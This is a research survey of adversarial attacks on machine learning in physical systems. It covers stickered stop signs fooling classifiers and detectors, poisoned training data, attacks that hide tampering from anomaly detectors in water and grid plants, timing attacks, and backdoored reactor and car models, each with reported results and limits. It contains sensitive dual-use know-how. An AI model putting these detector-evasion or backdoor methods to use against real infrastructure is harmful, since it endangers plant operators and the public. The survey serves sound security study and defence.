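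The researchers trained two road-sign classifiers. One classified 17 types of American sign with 91% accuracy. The other was trained on German signs, with American stop signs added, and was 95.7% accurate. In stationary tests, the researchers photographed the signs from 15 positions between 1.5 and 12 m away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. In drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone from a car that started about 76 m away and travelled at up to 32 km/h on a straight road, then classified every tenth frame. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the attacker's chosen speed limit, and only where it had labelled an unaltered sign correctly.

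| Classifier | Alteration of the stop sign | Stationary success | Drive-by success |
|---|---|---|---|
| American signs | Full poster | 100% | 100% |
| American signs | Graffiti-style lettering | 66.7% | Not tested |
| American signs | Abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| German signs | Abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

The drive-by results suggest that voting over frames would not reliably correct the error. If the classifier assigns the same wrong label to about 85% of frames, a majority vote will usually return that label, unless the correctly classified frames fall close together.

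The researchers had cropped every image by hand so that it showed only the sign. When they cropped less precisely, the attack's success rate in producing the chosen wrong label fell to 70% for the American classifier and 60% for the German one. The classifiers gave any wrong label 90% and 100% of the time, respectively. The researchers did not control the lighting or test an attacker who lacked access to the model. The road-sign experiments tested only classifiers, and the labels did not control the car.

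### Finding the sign as well as naming it

A car's camera films a whole street, so the software has to find a sign before it can label it. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the images and videos of the stickered signs. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The team considered the result too clear to need a statistical test.

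They gave several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool. Cropping tightly around a sign and resizing the result removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the earlier tests may have avoided the variation they were meant to test. The road-sign classifiers also worked on images of only 32 by 32 pixels, in which a few changed pixels matter more. A detector's boxes are rarely centred on the object, so the pattern's position within the box varies. The sign's surroundings may also help the detector.

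Two months later, the same group did what they had said nobody had yet done. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) took frames from 12 videos shot by a camera approaching stop signs. They searched for one pattern that lowered Faster R-CNN's highest stop-sign score in every frame, then printed it and stuck it over a real sign.

Three patterns fooled the detector when the researchers inserted them digitally into the videos, but only the most extreme one worked reliably as a printed sign. Across all physical tests, Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 37% of frames, compared with 74% for a normal sign nearby. It detected the two milder patterns in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for the normal sign, so neither had a clear effect. The next table gives the results for the brighter of two prints of the extreme pattern.

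| Background and range | Altered sign, Faster R-CNN | Normal sign, Faster R-CNN | Altered sign, YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees, far | 0 of 17 frames | 11 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Trees, medium | 1 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Trees, near | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Sky, far | 0 of 28 | 0 of 24 | 11 of 28 |
| Sky, medium | 0 of 13 | 2 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Sky, near | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 | 10 of 24 |

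Both detectors almost always missed the altered sign when it was against trees. Against the sky, Faster R-CNN missed both the altered and normal signs at far and medium range, so those misses are weak evidence that the attack worked. At near range, it detected the altered sign almost every time. The normal sign was 20 inches across, compared with 30 for the altered one, which probably made the normal sign harder to detect from a distance.

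Lu and colleagues could not get the same effect with small stickers, which sometimes hid a distant sign in digital tests but never one at medium or near range. Eykholt and colleagues, however, reported that an improved version of their own method had fooled YOLO without any cropping. By the end of 2017, both groups had shown that physical attacks on detectors were possible, though Lu and colleagues' results suggest that such attacks needed large, obvious changes and favourable conditions.

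### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter the training data can mislead a classifier without changing the scene it observes. Park, Weimer and Lee (2017), in *Resilient Linear Classification*, studied this threat specifically for cyber-physical systems. Cars, building energy systems and insulin pumps were beginning to learn from data that attackers might alter through a car's internal network, a false GPS signal or a hospital's data centre. Existing methods for handling bad training data mostly assumed either random errors or an attacker whose goals the designer knew.

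They assumed instead that the attacker knows the learning method and all the data, has unlimited computing power and can replace a limited number of training examples in each of two classes. Their measure of resilience is the worst result such an attacker can achieve:

$$V=\max_{D,\,D_\alpha}\ \max\big(\text{false-positive rate},\ \text{false-negative rate}\big)$$

The method trains a classifier on the altered data $D_\alpha$, and the two error rates are that classifier's error rates on the original data $D$. The maximum is over all data sets and all alterations within the attacker's limit. If $V$ is 1, the attacker can make the classifier get every example of one class wrong.

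By this measure, a single altered example can defeat a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for drawing a dividing line between two classes. An SVM penalises a training example more heavily the further it lies on the wrong side of the line. An attacker can therefore place one example so far on the wrong side that it outweighs all the others and moves the line.

A method that minimises the number of mistakes avoids this, since a distant example still counts as only one mistake. But it can fail once the attacker alters half of either class, or as many examples in total as the smaller class contains. Park and colleagues therefore required the line to classify more than half of each class correctly. They proved that $V$ then stays below 1 as long as the attacker alters less than half of each class, and that none of the linear methods they considered can withstand the alteration of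 half a class.

They tried all three methods on heart recordings used to detect irregular heartbeats, with 37 examples in one class and 49 in the other. The table shows the error rate in the worse-affected class of the original data.

| Altered examples | SVM | Fewest mistakes | Fewest mistakes with majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 37 (16 and 21) | 100% | 100% | 59.5% |

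A heart monitor that misses 59.5% of one class can still count as "resilient" here, but it is of no use to a patient. The general guarantee is similarly weak. With 50 examples in each class and 10 altered in each, it allows an error rate of up to 60% in one class. An attacker may also need to alter very few examples to reach half of a class, just five if a plant has records of only ten real faults.

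The proofs cover only linear classifiers with two classes, and assume that a line can separate the original data perfectly. The calculation was so slow that the heart test used only a fifth of the training data. The test measured errors on the original training examples, not on new patients. The measure counts errors on ordinary data, so it would miss a backdoor. Limiting each value to a plausible range could stop the single distant example, but Park and colleagues pointed out that designers may not know the range, and that an attacker might alter the data after this check.

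### From a wrong label to an accident

The two sides in the road-sign dispute disagreed about whether a classifier would mislabel the sign, but neither let the label control a vehicle's brakes to test what the car would do. Lu and colleagues wrote in July 2017 that mistaking a stop sign for a minimum speed sign "could lead to fatal car accidents", and Eykholt and colleagues warned of severe consequences for autonomous driving. Lu and colleagues came closest to modelling the rest of the car when they proposed a majority vote, but they did not build it into a working controller.

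Later summaries sometimes dropped the distinction. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the stickered stop sign can confuse an autonomous vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint". The experiment had tested two classifiers, using hand-cropped images and a limited set of positions. In *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, Yan and Yin (2025) still infer a "huge risk" for automated driving directly from false predictions.

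In *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, Papernot (2018) argued that the security of a model and of the system around it depend on each other, and that some security properties make sense only for the whole system. A car whose classifier misreads a sign may still have a map that shows the junction, a second sensor that detects crossing traffic or a driver who brakes. Later studies, including *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023), re-tested sign attacks in complete driving systems.

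## Deceiving learned alarm systems in plants and power grids, 2017–2026

Most learned classifiers in plants and power grids use sensor readings, rather than the images used in the stop-sign experiments, and usually serve as alarms. Cárdenas and colleagues built such an alarm in 2011 from a linear model of a reactor, but the equations of a large plant with dozens of pumps, tanks and valves are hard to write down. By 2017, researchers were training neural networks on recorded data to do the same job. Others then asked whether an attacker already interfering with a plant could alter the readings so that the network raised no alarm.

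### Learning what normal looks like

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Engineers train it on recordings of normal operation, so it learns which readings go together, for example that flow rises when a pump speeds up. If later readings break such a pattern, the network reproduces them badly. A reconstruction-based anomaly detector measures how badly. If $r_i$ is one of $n$ readings and $v_i$ is the network's version of it, the average error is

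$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_i-v_i)^2,$$

and the detector raises an alarm when $\varepsilon$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$. This resembles the residual test in power grids, except that the expected values come from past data instead of known equations.

In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019), Erba, Taormina and colleagues attacked a reconstruction-based detector for water networks that two of them had published in 2018. The detector averages its reconstruction error over several time steps so that a brief glitch does not set off an alarm, and its threshold lies above 99.5% of the errors on normal training data. Training needs no examples of attacks, which is a large advantage because plants have few recordings of attacks and cannot safely stage more.

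A hypothetical pumping station reports pump speed, flow, pressure and tank level, each scaled from 0 to 1. An attacker has closed a valve, so the pump is running fast but the flow is only 0.2. The detector's network reproduces the flow as 0.7, normal for that pump speed, and the other three readings to within 0.05. The error is (0.5² + 3 × 0.05²)/4, or about 0.064, which is above the threshold of 0.01, so the detector raises an alarm. If the attacker reports a flow of 0.7, the error drops to about 0.002 and the alarm stops, although the true flow is still 0.2.

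### Why image attacks do not carry over

Someone who alters a picture file can change every pixel, but an attacker who has broken into one pumping station in a water network controls only the readings from that station. The network's sensors report through several PLCs, which may be kilometres apart.

An attacker's false readings must also be consistent with the other sensor readings. A false flow reading may contradict a pressure reading that the attacker cannot alter, whereas changing one pixel of a photograph does not make the neighbouring pixel impossible. Erba and colleagues use the term "contextual anomaly" for a value that is normal by itself but wrong given the readings around it. Autoencoders are good at detecting such anomalies.

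An attacker falsifying a plant's readings also has little time, whereas someone altering an image can spend hours on it. The plant sends its next readings within seconds, and they depend on what the process has just done, so the attacker must calculate each false reading before the next one is due.

The starting point also differs because the true readings are already abnormal. To make them look normal, the attacker must find changes $\delta$ to the readings they control that bring $\varepsilon$ below $\theta$. Trial and error on the live detector is risky because every failed attempt may raise the alarm.

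### Hiding an attack on a water network

Erba and colleagues used two datasets. BATADAL comes from a simulated water distribution network and has 43 readings every 15 minutes. WADI comes from a real, small-scale network at the Singapore University of Technology and Design and has 82 readings every second. Both include periods in which someone physically manipulated the system, for example by switching pumps or valves.

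The study compared three ways of hiding abnormal periods from the detector. In the replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded at the same hour on an earlier, normal day. In the white-box attack, the attacker has a copy of the detector, finds the reading with the largest error, tries other values from that reading's normal range, and repeats this until the error is low enough or time runs out. In the black-box attack, the attacker trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal traffic and uses it to turn abnormal readings into similar but normal-looking ones. This attacker knows nothing about the detector except its general type.

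The table shows recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flagged. A lower number is better for the attacker.

| Readings under the attacker's control | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL, all 43 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| BATADAL, 25 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| BATADAL, those of one PLC | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| WADI, all 82 | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
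| WADI, 30 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| WADI, 4 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| WADI, those of one PLC | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying old readings works almost perfectly for an attacker who controls every reading, and it needs no calculation. With only partial control, replay often makes detection more likely, because the old readings don't match the current ones. In the pumping station above, suppose the pump was off at this hour yesterday. Replaying yesterday's flow of zero would raise the error from 0.064 to about 0.12, so the attacker would do better to leave the reading unchanged.

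Erba and colleagues conclude that replay raises more alarms than it prevents unless the attacker controls about 95% of the readings. This fits BATADAL reasonably well, at least for the sets of sensors they selected, but is too strong for WADI. There, replaying four well-chosen readings out of 82 reduced recall to 0.44, replaying 15 to 60 made detection more likely, and replaying 70 (85%) reduced recall to 0.55.

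The most striking result is the fall from 0.68 to 0.12 with only four of 82 readings altered. In this white-box attack, the researchers let the attacker alter the sensors that an unrestricted attack had changed most often for each physical manipulation. A real intruder would be limited to the sensors connected to the device they had broken into. However, the white-box attack did equally well when limited to the readings of one WADI PLC, so the result does not depend entirely on the favourable choice of sensors.

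Recall was only 0.68 even when attackers made no attempt to hide, so the detector already missed about a third of the time under attack. Because recall counts time steps, a value of 0.12 means that the detector missed 88% of the time under attack, not 88% of the attacks. A few flagged time steps in a long attack may still alert an operator.

The black-box attack also worked against detectors with different designs. Erba and colleagues built two more detectors, one based on a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which processes readings in sequence, and one on a convolutional network. When the attacker controlled all 43 BATADAL readings, recall fell from 0.63 to 0.12 for the LSTM detector and from 0.67 to 0.18 for the convolutional one. The attacker's autoencoder and the detectors had all learned the plant's normal behavior from data from the same simulated network. With only 5% of the normal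 recordings, the attacker still reduced the original detector's recall to 0.22 on average.

The researchers ran the detector live on the WADI system and carried out five physical manipulations lasting one to 22 minutes. The detector caught four of them when they were not concealed, and none when either new attack was used to hide them. The black-box attack needed about five milliseconds per set of readings, and new readings arrived every ten seconds. This timing is good evidence that the calculation is fast enough, but the test is weaker evidence about what intruders could do, because the attacker controlled every reading and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of intercepting network traffic.

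### What concealment gains an attacker

In Erba and colleagues' model, the attacker alters the data that PLCs send to the supervisory computer, where the detector runs. The PLCs keep controlling the process with the readings they have, so the false readings sent to the detector did not move any valves. All the physical effects came from a separate manipulation that was already under way.

Concealment only gives the attacker more time before anyone responds. Little can therefore be inferred about physical risk from recall figures without comparing them with how long the particular manipulation takes to create a hazard. This study did not make that comparison.

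Even so, an attacker may gain that time by altering only a few sensors. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) summarises a separate study by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks on a water treatment system from an LSTM detector by altering an average of 2.87 of 12 sensors.

### Readings that obey the laws of physics

An attacker's autoencoder learns physical relationships only approximately, but a control centre may check them exactly. If one cable splits into two, the current in the first must equal the sum of the currents in the other two. In *ConAML*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2020) designed an attack that obeys such rules. In Erba's main attacks, the attacker could read every sensor, but Li and colleagues' most restricted attacker can read and change only compromised sensors and has no access to the detector.

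Many physical rules are linear, so they can be written as $\Phi M=b$, where $M$ is the list of readings under the attacker's control and $\Phi$ and $b$ are fixed numbers. If the true readings satisfy the rules, the altered readings $M+\Delta$ do so exactly when

$$\Phi\Delta=0.$$

The attacker can choose some of the changes freely and must calculate the others from them. Suppose the three current meters read 10, 6 and 4 amperes, and the first reading must equal the sum of the other two. Using their model, the attacker raises the second reading by 1 and lowers the third by 0.4. The first must then rise by 0.6, giving 10.6, 7 and 3.6. The search repeats such steps until the model's label changes. This "best-effort" method may miss the most effective change.

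An attacker who cannot see some of the readings trains a substitute detector on similar historical data and looks for one change that works for many plausible values of those readings.

Li and colleagues first tried this kind of attack on a simulated power grid with 39 nodes and 46 measured power flows. Researchers had proposed using neural networks to detect false data injection because the residual test cannot catch it. The network in this study was 98.3% accurate. The attacker made a second change to data that was already false, chosen so that the result would pass both the residual test and the network. The most restricted attacker usually succeeded. The network caught 14.4% of the false data when the attacker controlled 10 measurements, 4.3% with 13 and 28.1% with 15. Controlling more measurements did not always help, because it added rules that the false data had to satisfy. Calculating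 a change took about 0.2 seconds or less, which is fast enough to finish between readings, since grid control systems typically collect them every two to four seconds.

On the same grid, Erba and colleagues' autoencoder method fooled the network every time, but over 90% of its false readings broke the physical rules, so the residual test would have removed them. Adding an exact physical check to a learned detector can therefore strengthen the defence, at least against an attacker who prepares for only one of the two.

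The second trial used data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore that is widely used for such studies. Its pipes impose inequalities on the flow readings, such as that the flow at one meter cannot exceed the flow at another upstream. When the attacker controlled two, five or seven flow meters, a detector that had been 97.2% accurate caught between 1.1% and 2.3% of the altered readings.

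These figures are weaker evidence of a practical threat than the power results, although they look more alarming. The "anomalies" were normal readings with random noise added, so the experiment did not test whether an attacker could hide the effects of a real manipulation, such as an overflowing tank. The restricted attacker's changes were also small, roughly a tenth of the size that an attacker not bound by physical rules could achieve, and small errors in a flow reading may not affect the process.

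Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the rules. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) removes much of that assumption by extracting linear rules from normal SWaT and WADI data. These rules are weighted sums of readings that hardly change in normal operation. The sums grow when something is wrong, so a plant's engineers could also use them for detection. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) points out that research has mostly used physical laws to improve attacks, and that nobody has measured how much a strict conservation law limits an attacker's options.

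### Detectors combined with rule checkers

Many plants already have a rule checker, a simple physical check consisting of conditions that should always hold, which engineers program into the PLCs. One rule for SWaT requires a tank's inlet valve to be open 12 seconds after the level falls to 500 mm. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested attacks that had to deceive both a rule checker and a neural network.

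Their detector predicted the plant's next state from the previous 12 seconds and added up the gaps between its predictions and the readings, much as Cárdenas and colleagues' detector had done with a linear model. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector and used the fast gradient sign method from image research. This method changes the readings to shrink the gaps during an attack, or to widen them during normal operation and cause a false alarm. The attacker had to handle valves and pumps separately, since an impossible reading, such as a valve 1% beyond open, would reveal the manipulation.

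The table gives the results for SWaT. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| Altered data | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.86 | 89.4% |
| Sensors, by 1% | 0.62 | 0.53 | 52.4% |
| Sensors, by 10% | 0.65 | 0.58 | 48.8% |
| Sensors by 10%, plus valves and pumps | 0.12 | 0.84 | 28.8% |
| The same, adjusted to pass the rules | 0.14 | 0.76 | 39.6% |

The rule checker caught 88% of the attacks that altered valves and pumps, and accuracy recovered to 86.1%. Jia and colleagues then let the attacker search for combinations of valve and pump states that broke no rule, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates the best candidates found so far. The adjusted attacks passed the rule checker and brought accuracy back down to 39.6%.

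That search rests on the generous assumption that an attacker who does not know the rules can still find out whether any given data would pass them. On a live system, every failed attempt would raise an alarm, so in practice the attacker would need an offline copy of the checker. One rule, about a chemical sensor and two pumps, accounted for 71% of the detected attacks, while seven rules detected none. An attacker who guessed that one rule would be much closer to passing the check.

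Jia and colleagues worked with recorded data, so no process reacted to the false readings, and they state that they did not examine whether the attack could break the plant. They also labelled moments as attacks according to whether the altered readings left their acceptable range, so part of the change in the scores may come from relabelling.

As a defence, the researchers trained additional classifiers to tell altered data from genuine data. On SWaT, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on the smallest alterations recognised all four kinds about 99% of the time. One trained only on 10% sensor alterations did no better than guessing on the 1% ones. Training on subtle examples therefore seems better, but the researchers did not test an attacker who adapts to the new classifier.

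Others have tried to build that adaptation into the training. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, repeatedly trained a simulated attacker and a detector against each other and reported better detection of new attacks. However, such a detector is trained only on the attacks that its simulated opponent finds. Erba and colleagues suggested a more direct remedy, which is to have every sensor authenticate its messages so that an attacker on the network can no longer rewrite them. Many plants use decades-old equipment that cannot do this, and authentication does not help if the attacker controls the sensor or the PLC itself.

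### Attacks on timing

Authentication also does not guarantee when a message arrives. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* notes that earlier concealment attacks assume the attacker can rewrite values from field devices. It describes an attack that changes only when those values arrive.

Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026), in *Baiting AI*, tested a timing attack on physical equipment. In their testbed, a Siemens programmable logic controller (PLC) mixes liquids from two tanks in a third. The attacker delays some messages between the PLC and its valves and sensors, aiming to wear out the valves and spoil the mixture without setting off an alarm. The researchers trained two programs by trial and error in a simulation, one to choose when to act and the other to choose which messages to delay. They then tried the trained attack on the testbed against five kinds of neural-network detector.

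The attack's success depended heavily on the attacker's knowledge. The detector's recall fell moderately against a black-box attacker and almost to zero against a white-box one. Unlike the studies of recorded water data, this one also measured effects on the physical process. With the settings the researchers chose, throughput fell by a few percent and the valves and pumps switched more often. The attack slowly causes wear and poor quality instead of a spill. Batch processes suit such an attack because their timing varies anyway. The researchers expect it to be harder in fast motion control and safety systems, where a delay of milliseconds can be noticeable.

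### Contaminated training data

Autoencoders and similar detectors treat everything in their training data as normal, so they learn to accept an attack if the data includes a recording of it. This can happen by accident, for instance if someone labels the start of an incident a few minutes late or merges the wrong files.

In August 2026, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues compared 11 detectors on SWaT data in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*. They contaminated the normal training data with randomly chosen attack readings, with attack readings close to the normal average, or with noise in some of the normal readings, in amounts from 1% to 10% of the training data. They scored each detector by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

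| Detector | Basis of its judgement | F1, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction of a 30-step sequence | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | How crowded the surrounding data are | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction of one set of readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training example | 0.848 | 0.648 |
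| One-class SVM | A boundary around the normal data | 0.814 | 0.068 |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Reconstruction from a few linear combinations | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The detectors that did best on clean data were often the most fragile. With 1% random attack readings in the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector's score fell from 0.848 to about 0.335 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.881 to about 0.440. The nearest-neighbour detector compares each reading with its closest neighbours, so even a few attack examples in training can give later attack readings a close match. PCA summarises the whole data set, so a few bad examples change it less. Added noise had little effect on any detector at the one strength tested.

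Ozbek and colleagues did not show that PCA or an SVM is safe against poisoning, because they added existing attack readings rather than calculating the most harmful ones. They cite work from 2009 in which deliberate poisoning distorted PCA detectors, and Park, Weimer and Lee showed that a single extreme example can ruin an ordinary two-class SVM. Stability also has limited value if the detector is poor to begin with. The isolation forest did no worse after poisoning, but it missed 42% of attack readings even with clean training data.

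The test may also exaggerate the danger for most of the detectors. The researchers split the data at random, so readings from the same attack, perhaps a second apart, could appear in both the training and the test data. A plant whose records contain one old attack might still detect a different one. But the researchers also made detection easier by always setting the alarm threshold with correctly labelled data that included known attacks. Many plants do not have such data.

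Attackers can also target the threshold that triggers an alarm. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* cites a study in which Islam and colleagues poison the calculation that sets this threshold, and another in which a power grid's archived load records are corrupted before a detector is trained on them. Detectors that retrain while the plant is running give an attacker repeated chances to corrupt their training data. Jia and colleagues recount that Kravchik and colleagues falsified the signals of compromised sensors during retraining, so that the detector later missed particular attacks.

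### Flooding operators with alarms

Attacks on recall aim to prevent alarms, but an attacker can also defeat a detector by causing too many. This is technically easier because a false alarm needs only one reading that does not fit, while hiding a manipulation requires false readings that agree with everything the attacker cannot change. In the imaginary pumping station, the attacker would leave the valve open and report a flow of 0.2 instead of the true 0.7. The error would again be 0.064, and the detector would raise an alarm about a healthy pump.

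Jia and colleagues list loss of confidence in the detector as a goal of such attacks, and their results suggest that attackers could achieve it. When the attacker altered sensors, valves and pumps without breaking any rule, precision fell from 0.96 to 0.14, meaning that about six in seven alarms were false. Recall fell only from 0.86 to 0.76, so most of the lost accuracy came from false alarms rather than missed detections.

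False alarms already give operators little reason to trust these detectors. Erba and colleagues' WADI detector had a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which at one reading a second would mean about 860 wrongly flagged seconds a day, although averaging groups them into fewer, longer alarms. During seven hours without attacks on the live system, the detector raised two false alarms of ten minutes each.

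The precision figures in these studies also overstate how precise the detectors would be in real use, because attacks make up a large share of the test data. Suppose a plant is under attack for one hour a year and uses a detector with the WADI figures, a recall of 0.68 and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It would correctly flag about 2,450 seconds and wrongly flag about 315,000, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged seconds would fall during an attack. Operators might not notice if an attacker added a few more false alarms each day.

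A large number of alarms at least shows that something is wrong, and a detector that reports which reading has the largest error may lead an engineer to the sensor giving false readings. But the engineer may instead blame the detector, as staff at Maroochy first blamed the newly installed system. Neither Erba and colleagues nor Jia and colleagues tested how operators react, so it is unclear how many false alarms it takes before operators stop responding.

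If the alarm triggers an automatic shutdown, each false alarm stops production, so the attacker does not need to wear anyone down. Engineers can require the error to stay high for longer before the detector responds, but real attacks then also run longer before they are detected. They can also raise the threshold, but this makes attacks easier to hide. In the pumping station, doubling the threshold from 0.01 to 0.02 would reduce the lowest flow the attacker could report without an alarm from about 0.52 to 0.43.

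## Tampering with the stored model and its hardware, 2017–2026

In most studies of plant alarms, the attackers only falsified the readings that the trained model received. An attacker can instead change the model so that it mislabels true readings. They might plant a backdoor during training, replace or edit the model file on the device, or flip bits in the memory that holds the weights. These methods require very different kinds of access, and ordinary accuracy tests catch only some of the changes.

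### Backdoors planted in training

Research on backdoored neural networks began in 2017 with image classifiers, including one for traffic signs. Let $f$ be the classifier, $w$ its weights, $x$ an ordinary input with the correct label $y$, $\delta$ the trigger and $t^*$ the label the attacker wants. A backdoored model satisfies two conditions:

$$f(x,w)=y \quad\text{and}\quad f(x+\delta,w)=t^*$$

An accuracy test checks only the network's normal task, because the test data does not contain the trigger. Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021) explain in *Robust Machine Learning Systems* that training leaves some neurons with weights too small to affect the output, and that these dormant neurons can learn the trigger without making the network worse at its normal task.

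The attacker must have access to the training data or training process, or supply the finished model. Training usually takes place on third-party cloud servers, according to Shafique and colleagues, so an attacker may never need to enter the plant or touch the car.

### A backdoor in a reactor classifier

Designers of small nuclear reactors want to run them remotely and with few staff, which would give learned models a larger part in control. *Autonomous System Subversion Tactics* (Spirito, Gomez and colleagues, 2022), written for Idaho National Laboratory, describes six attack scenarios, including a backdoored classifier, a compromised training environment, an insider who copies a model, and an attack on the video surveillance of nuclear material. Teams at two universities then built prototypes.

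The backdoor prototype used data from a reactor simulator called Asherah. A small neural network received 97 values, such as reactor power and steam generator readings, and labelled the reactor "steady" or "transient" (changing). The researchers started from a trained network and picked a neuron that strongly influenced the label they wanted. They calculated trigger values that strongly activated this neuron, then retrained the last layers on 200 samples, half of them with the trigger.

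At first the attack worked about 75% of the time when the trigger was meant to produce "transient", and 50% for "steady". The program chose the neuron with the most influence overall, which sometimes favoured the opposite label. Once the researchers corrected this, the attack succeeded in all 12 trials for "transient" and all six for "steady", and the classifier remained highly accurate on ordinary data. The trigger's features could be chosen at random, but it had to alter at least five or six of the 97. With fewer, accuracy on ordinary data dropped, so a normal test might have revealed the tampering.

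A false "steady" label could stop operators from responding to a real disturbance, and a false "transient" label could make them shut down a healthy reactor. However, the prototype worked on stored data, so no simulated reactor responded to its labels. The researchers had not yet tested the trigger on data outside the training set. When they attacked image classifiers with ten labels, accuracy on ordinary images fell noticeably, so the method may be harder to hide in a classifier with more than two labels.

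On a live plant, the attacker would also have to get five or six chosen values into the readings at the same moment. That takes much the same access as the concealment attacks on water plants do. In a follow-up report, *Autonomous System Inference, Trojan, and Adversarial Reprogramming Attack and Defense*, Spirito and Lamb (2023) suggest, but did not build, a trigger that the reactor could produce by itself, such as a particular sequence of power changes.

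### Corrupted training data in a reactor testbed

The experiments in the 2023 report used poisoning without a trigger. The testbed connected a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor to a real PLC, a database of training records and a computer running three learned models. An autoencoder monitored 70 plant variables for malfunctions, a classifier labelled one steam generator as steady or transient, and a forecaster predicted that generator's readings. The researchers built two versions of each model, one tuned by hand and the other with automatic tuning software. They left out a fourth model that would have chosen control actions.

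In the scenario, a contractor with access to the internal network during a reactor outage breaks into the database and sets every record of feedwater flow (the water entering the steam generator) to its maximum value. The models then retrain on these records. The malfunction detector and the classifier hardly changed, but the forecaster became much worse. During power changes, its average error rose from 0.20 to 5.02 in the hand-tuned version and from 0.014 to 7.18 in the automatically tuned version. The automatically tuned version overestimated the total flow by 210 kg/s.

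Testing on clean data would have revealed the damage, but testing on the corrupted database would have shown much less of it, since the automatically tuned forecaster's error on its own training data rose only from 0.012 to 0.097. Engineers therefore need test records that an intruder in the training database cannot access.

Spirito and Lamb inferred that a controller relying on the forecasts might give the steam generator too much water, or so little that it ran dry. They expected relief valves, emergency injection and the second steam generator to compensate, and thought the most plausible result was a shutdown and an investigation. Serious damage would require further attacks on the safety systems.

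They rated attacks on live data as the greatest risk and attacks on the model itself as the smallest, partly because retraining tends to overwrite changes to a model. That protection depends on the training data and training program being clean. An attacker who controls the training environment, as in one of the 2022 scenarios, can reinsert the backdoor each time the model is retrained.

The report offers only proposals on backdoors and "adversarial reprogramming" (making a model perform a different task). Its sample code for reprogramming just adds random noise to the readings, which would not let an attacker choose the output.

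### A backdoor that makes a car accelerate

In *Stop-and-Go*, Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) measured how a backdoored model affects a simulated physical system. The simulation had 21 vehicles on a 230 m circular track. One was a self-driving car whose neural network had been trained to smooth out traffic jams. The network outputs an acceleration instead of a label, so it is not a classifier, but a backdoor works in the same way.

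The trigger was a specific combination of the speeds and positions of nearby cars. The researchers retrained the network on both normal and triggered examples, and chose trigger values close to genuine traffic data so they would not stand out. In normal driving, the backdoored network lost at most 1% of its performance score.

In one attack, a malicious driver in front of the self-driving car brakes harder than an ordinary driver would. The network responds as if the car in front were speeding up, and accelerates into it. The trigger stays active as the gap closes, right up to the collision, so the attacker does not have to do anything more. In another attack, the trigger causes a traffic jam by making the self-driving car speed up and slow down.

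Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker needs only an ordinary car to use it. But the result comes from a simple simulated track, where the network controlled the acceleration directly. A real car might have a separate emergency brake that overrides the network.

### Searching for hidden triggers

Some tools examine a trained network for a pattern that would activate a backdoor. Others overlay a suspicious image on many test images and flag it if the label hardly changes. Wang and colleagues point out that most of these tools depend on properties of images. For example, blending two photographs gives another usable photograph, but averaging the positions of cars in two traffic scenes can produce an impossible arrangement.

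Defenders can also look for inputs that produce unusual activity inside the network. This method can find a backdoor only if they have some triggered examples, which they may have if they hold the poisoned training data but not if they bought the finished model.

Spirito and colleagues suggest checking whether one label accounts for most of a model's mistakes. In a classifier with only two labels, this pattern is weak evidence of tampering, because ordinary errors are often lopsided too. They also recommend retraining a purchased model on a small set of trusted data, in the hope of removing its response to the trigger. Another option is to remove dormant neurons, but this can make the model less accurate on normal inputs.

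### Replacing or editing the model file

An attacker who can write to a device's storage, or who controls the server that sends its updates, can replace the model without touching the training data. A crude edit will cause errors that an accuracy test can find, but engineers often test a model only before installing it. A replacement with a backdoor could pass even a test run after installation. It might ignore one kind of obstacle, or keep an alarm silent during a particular fault.

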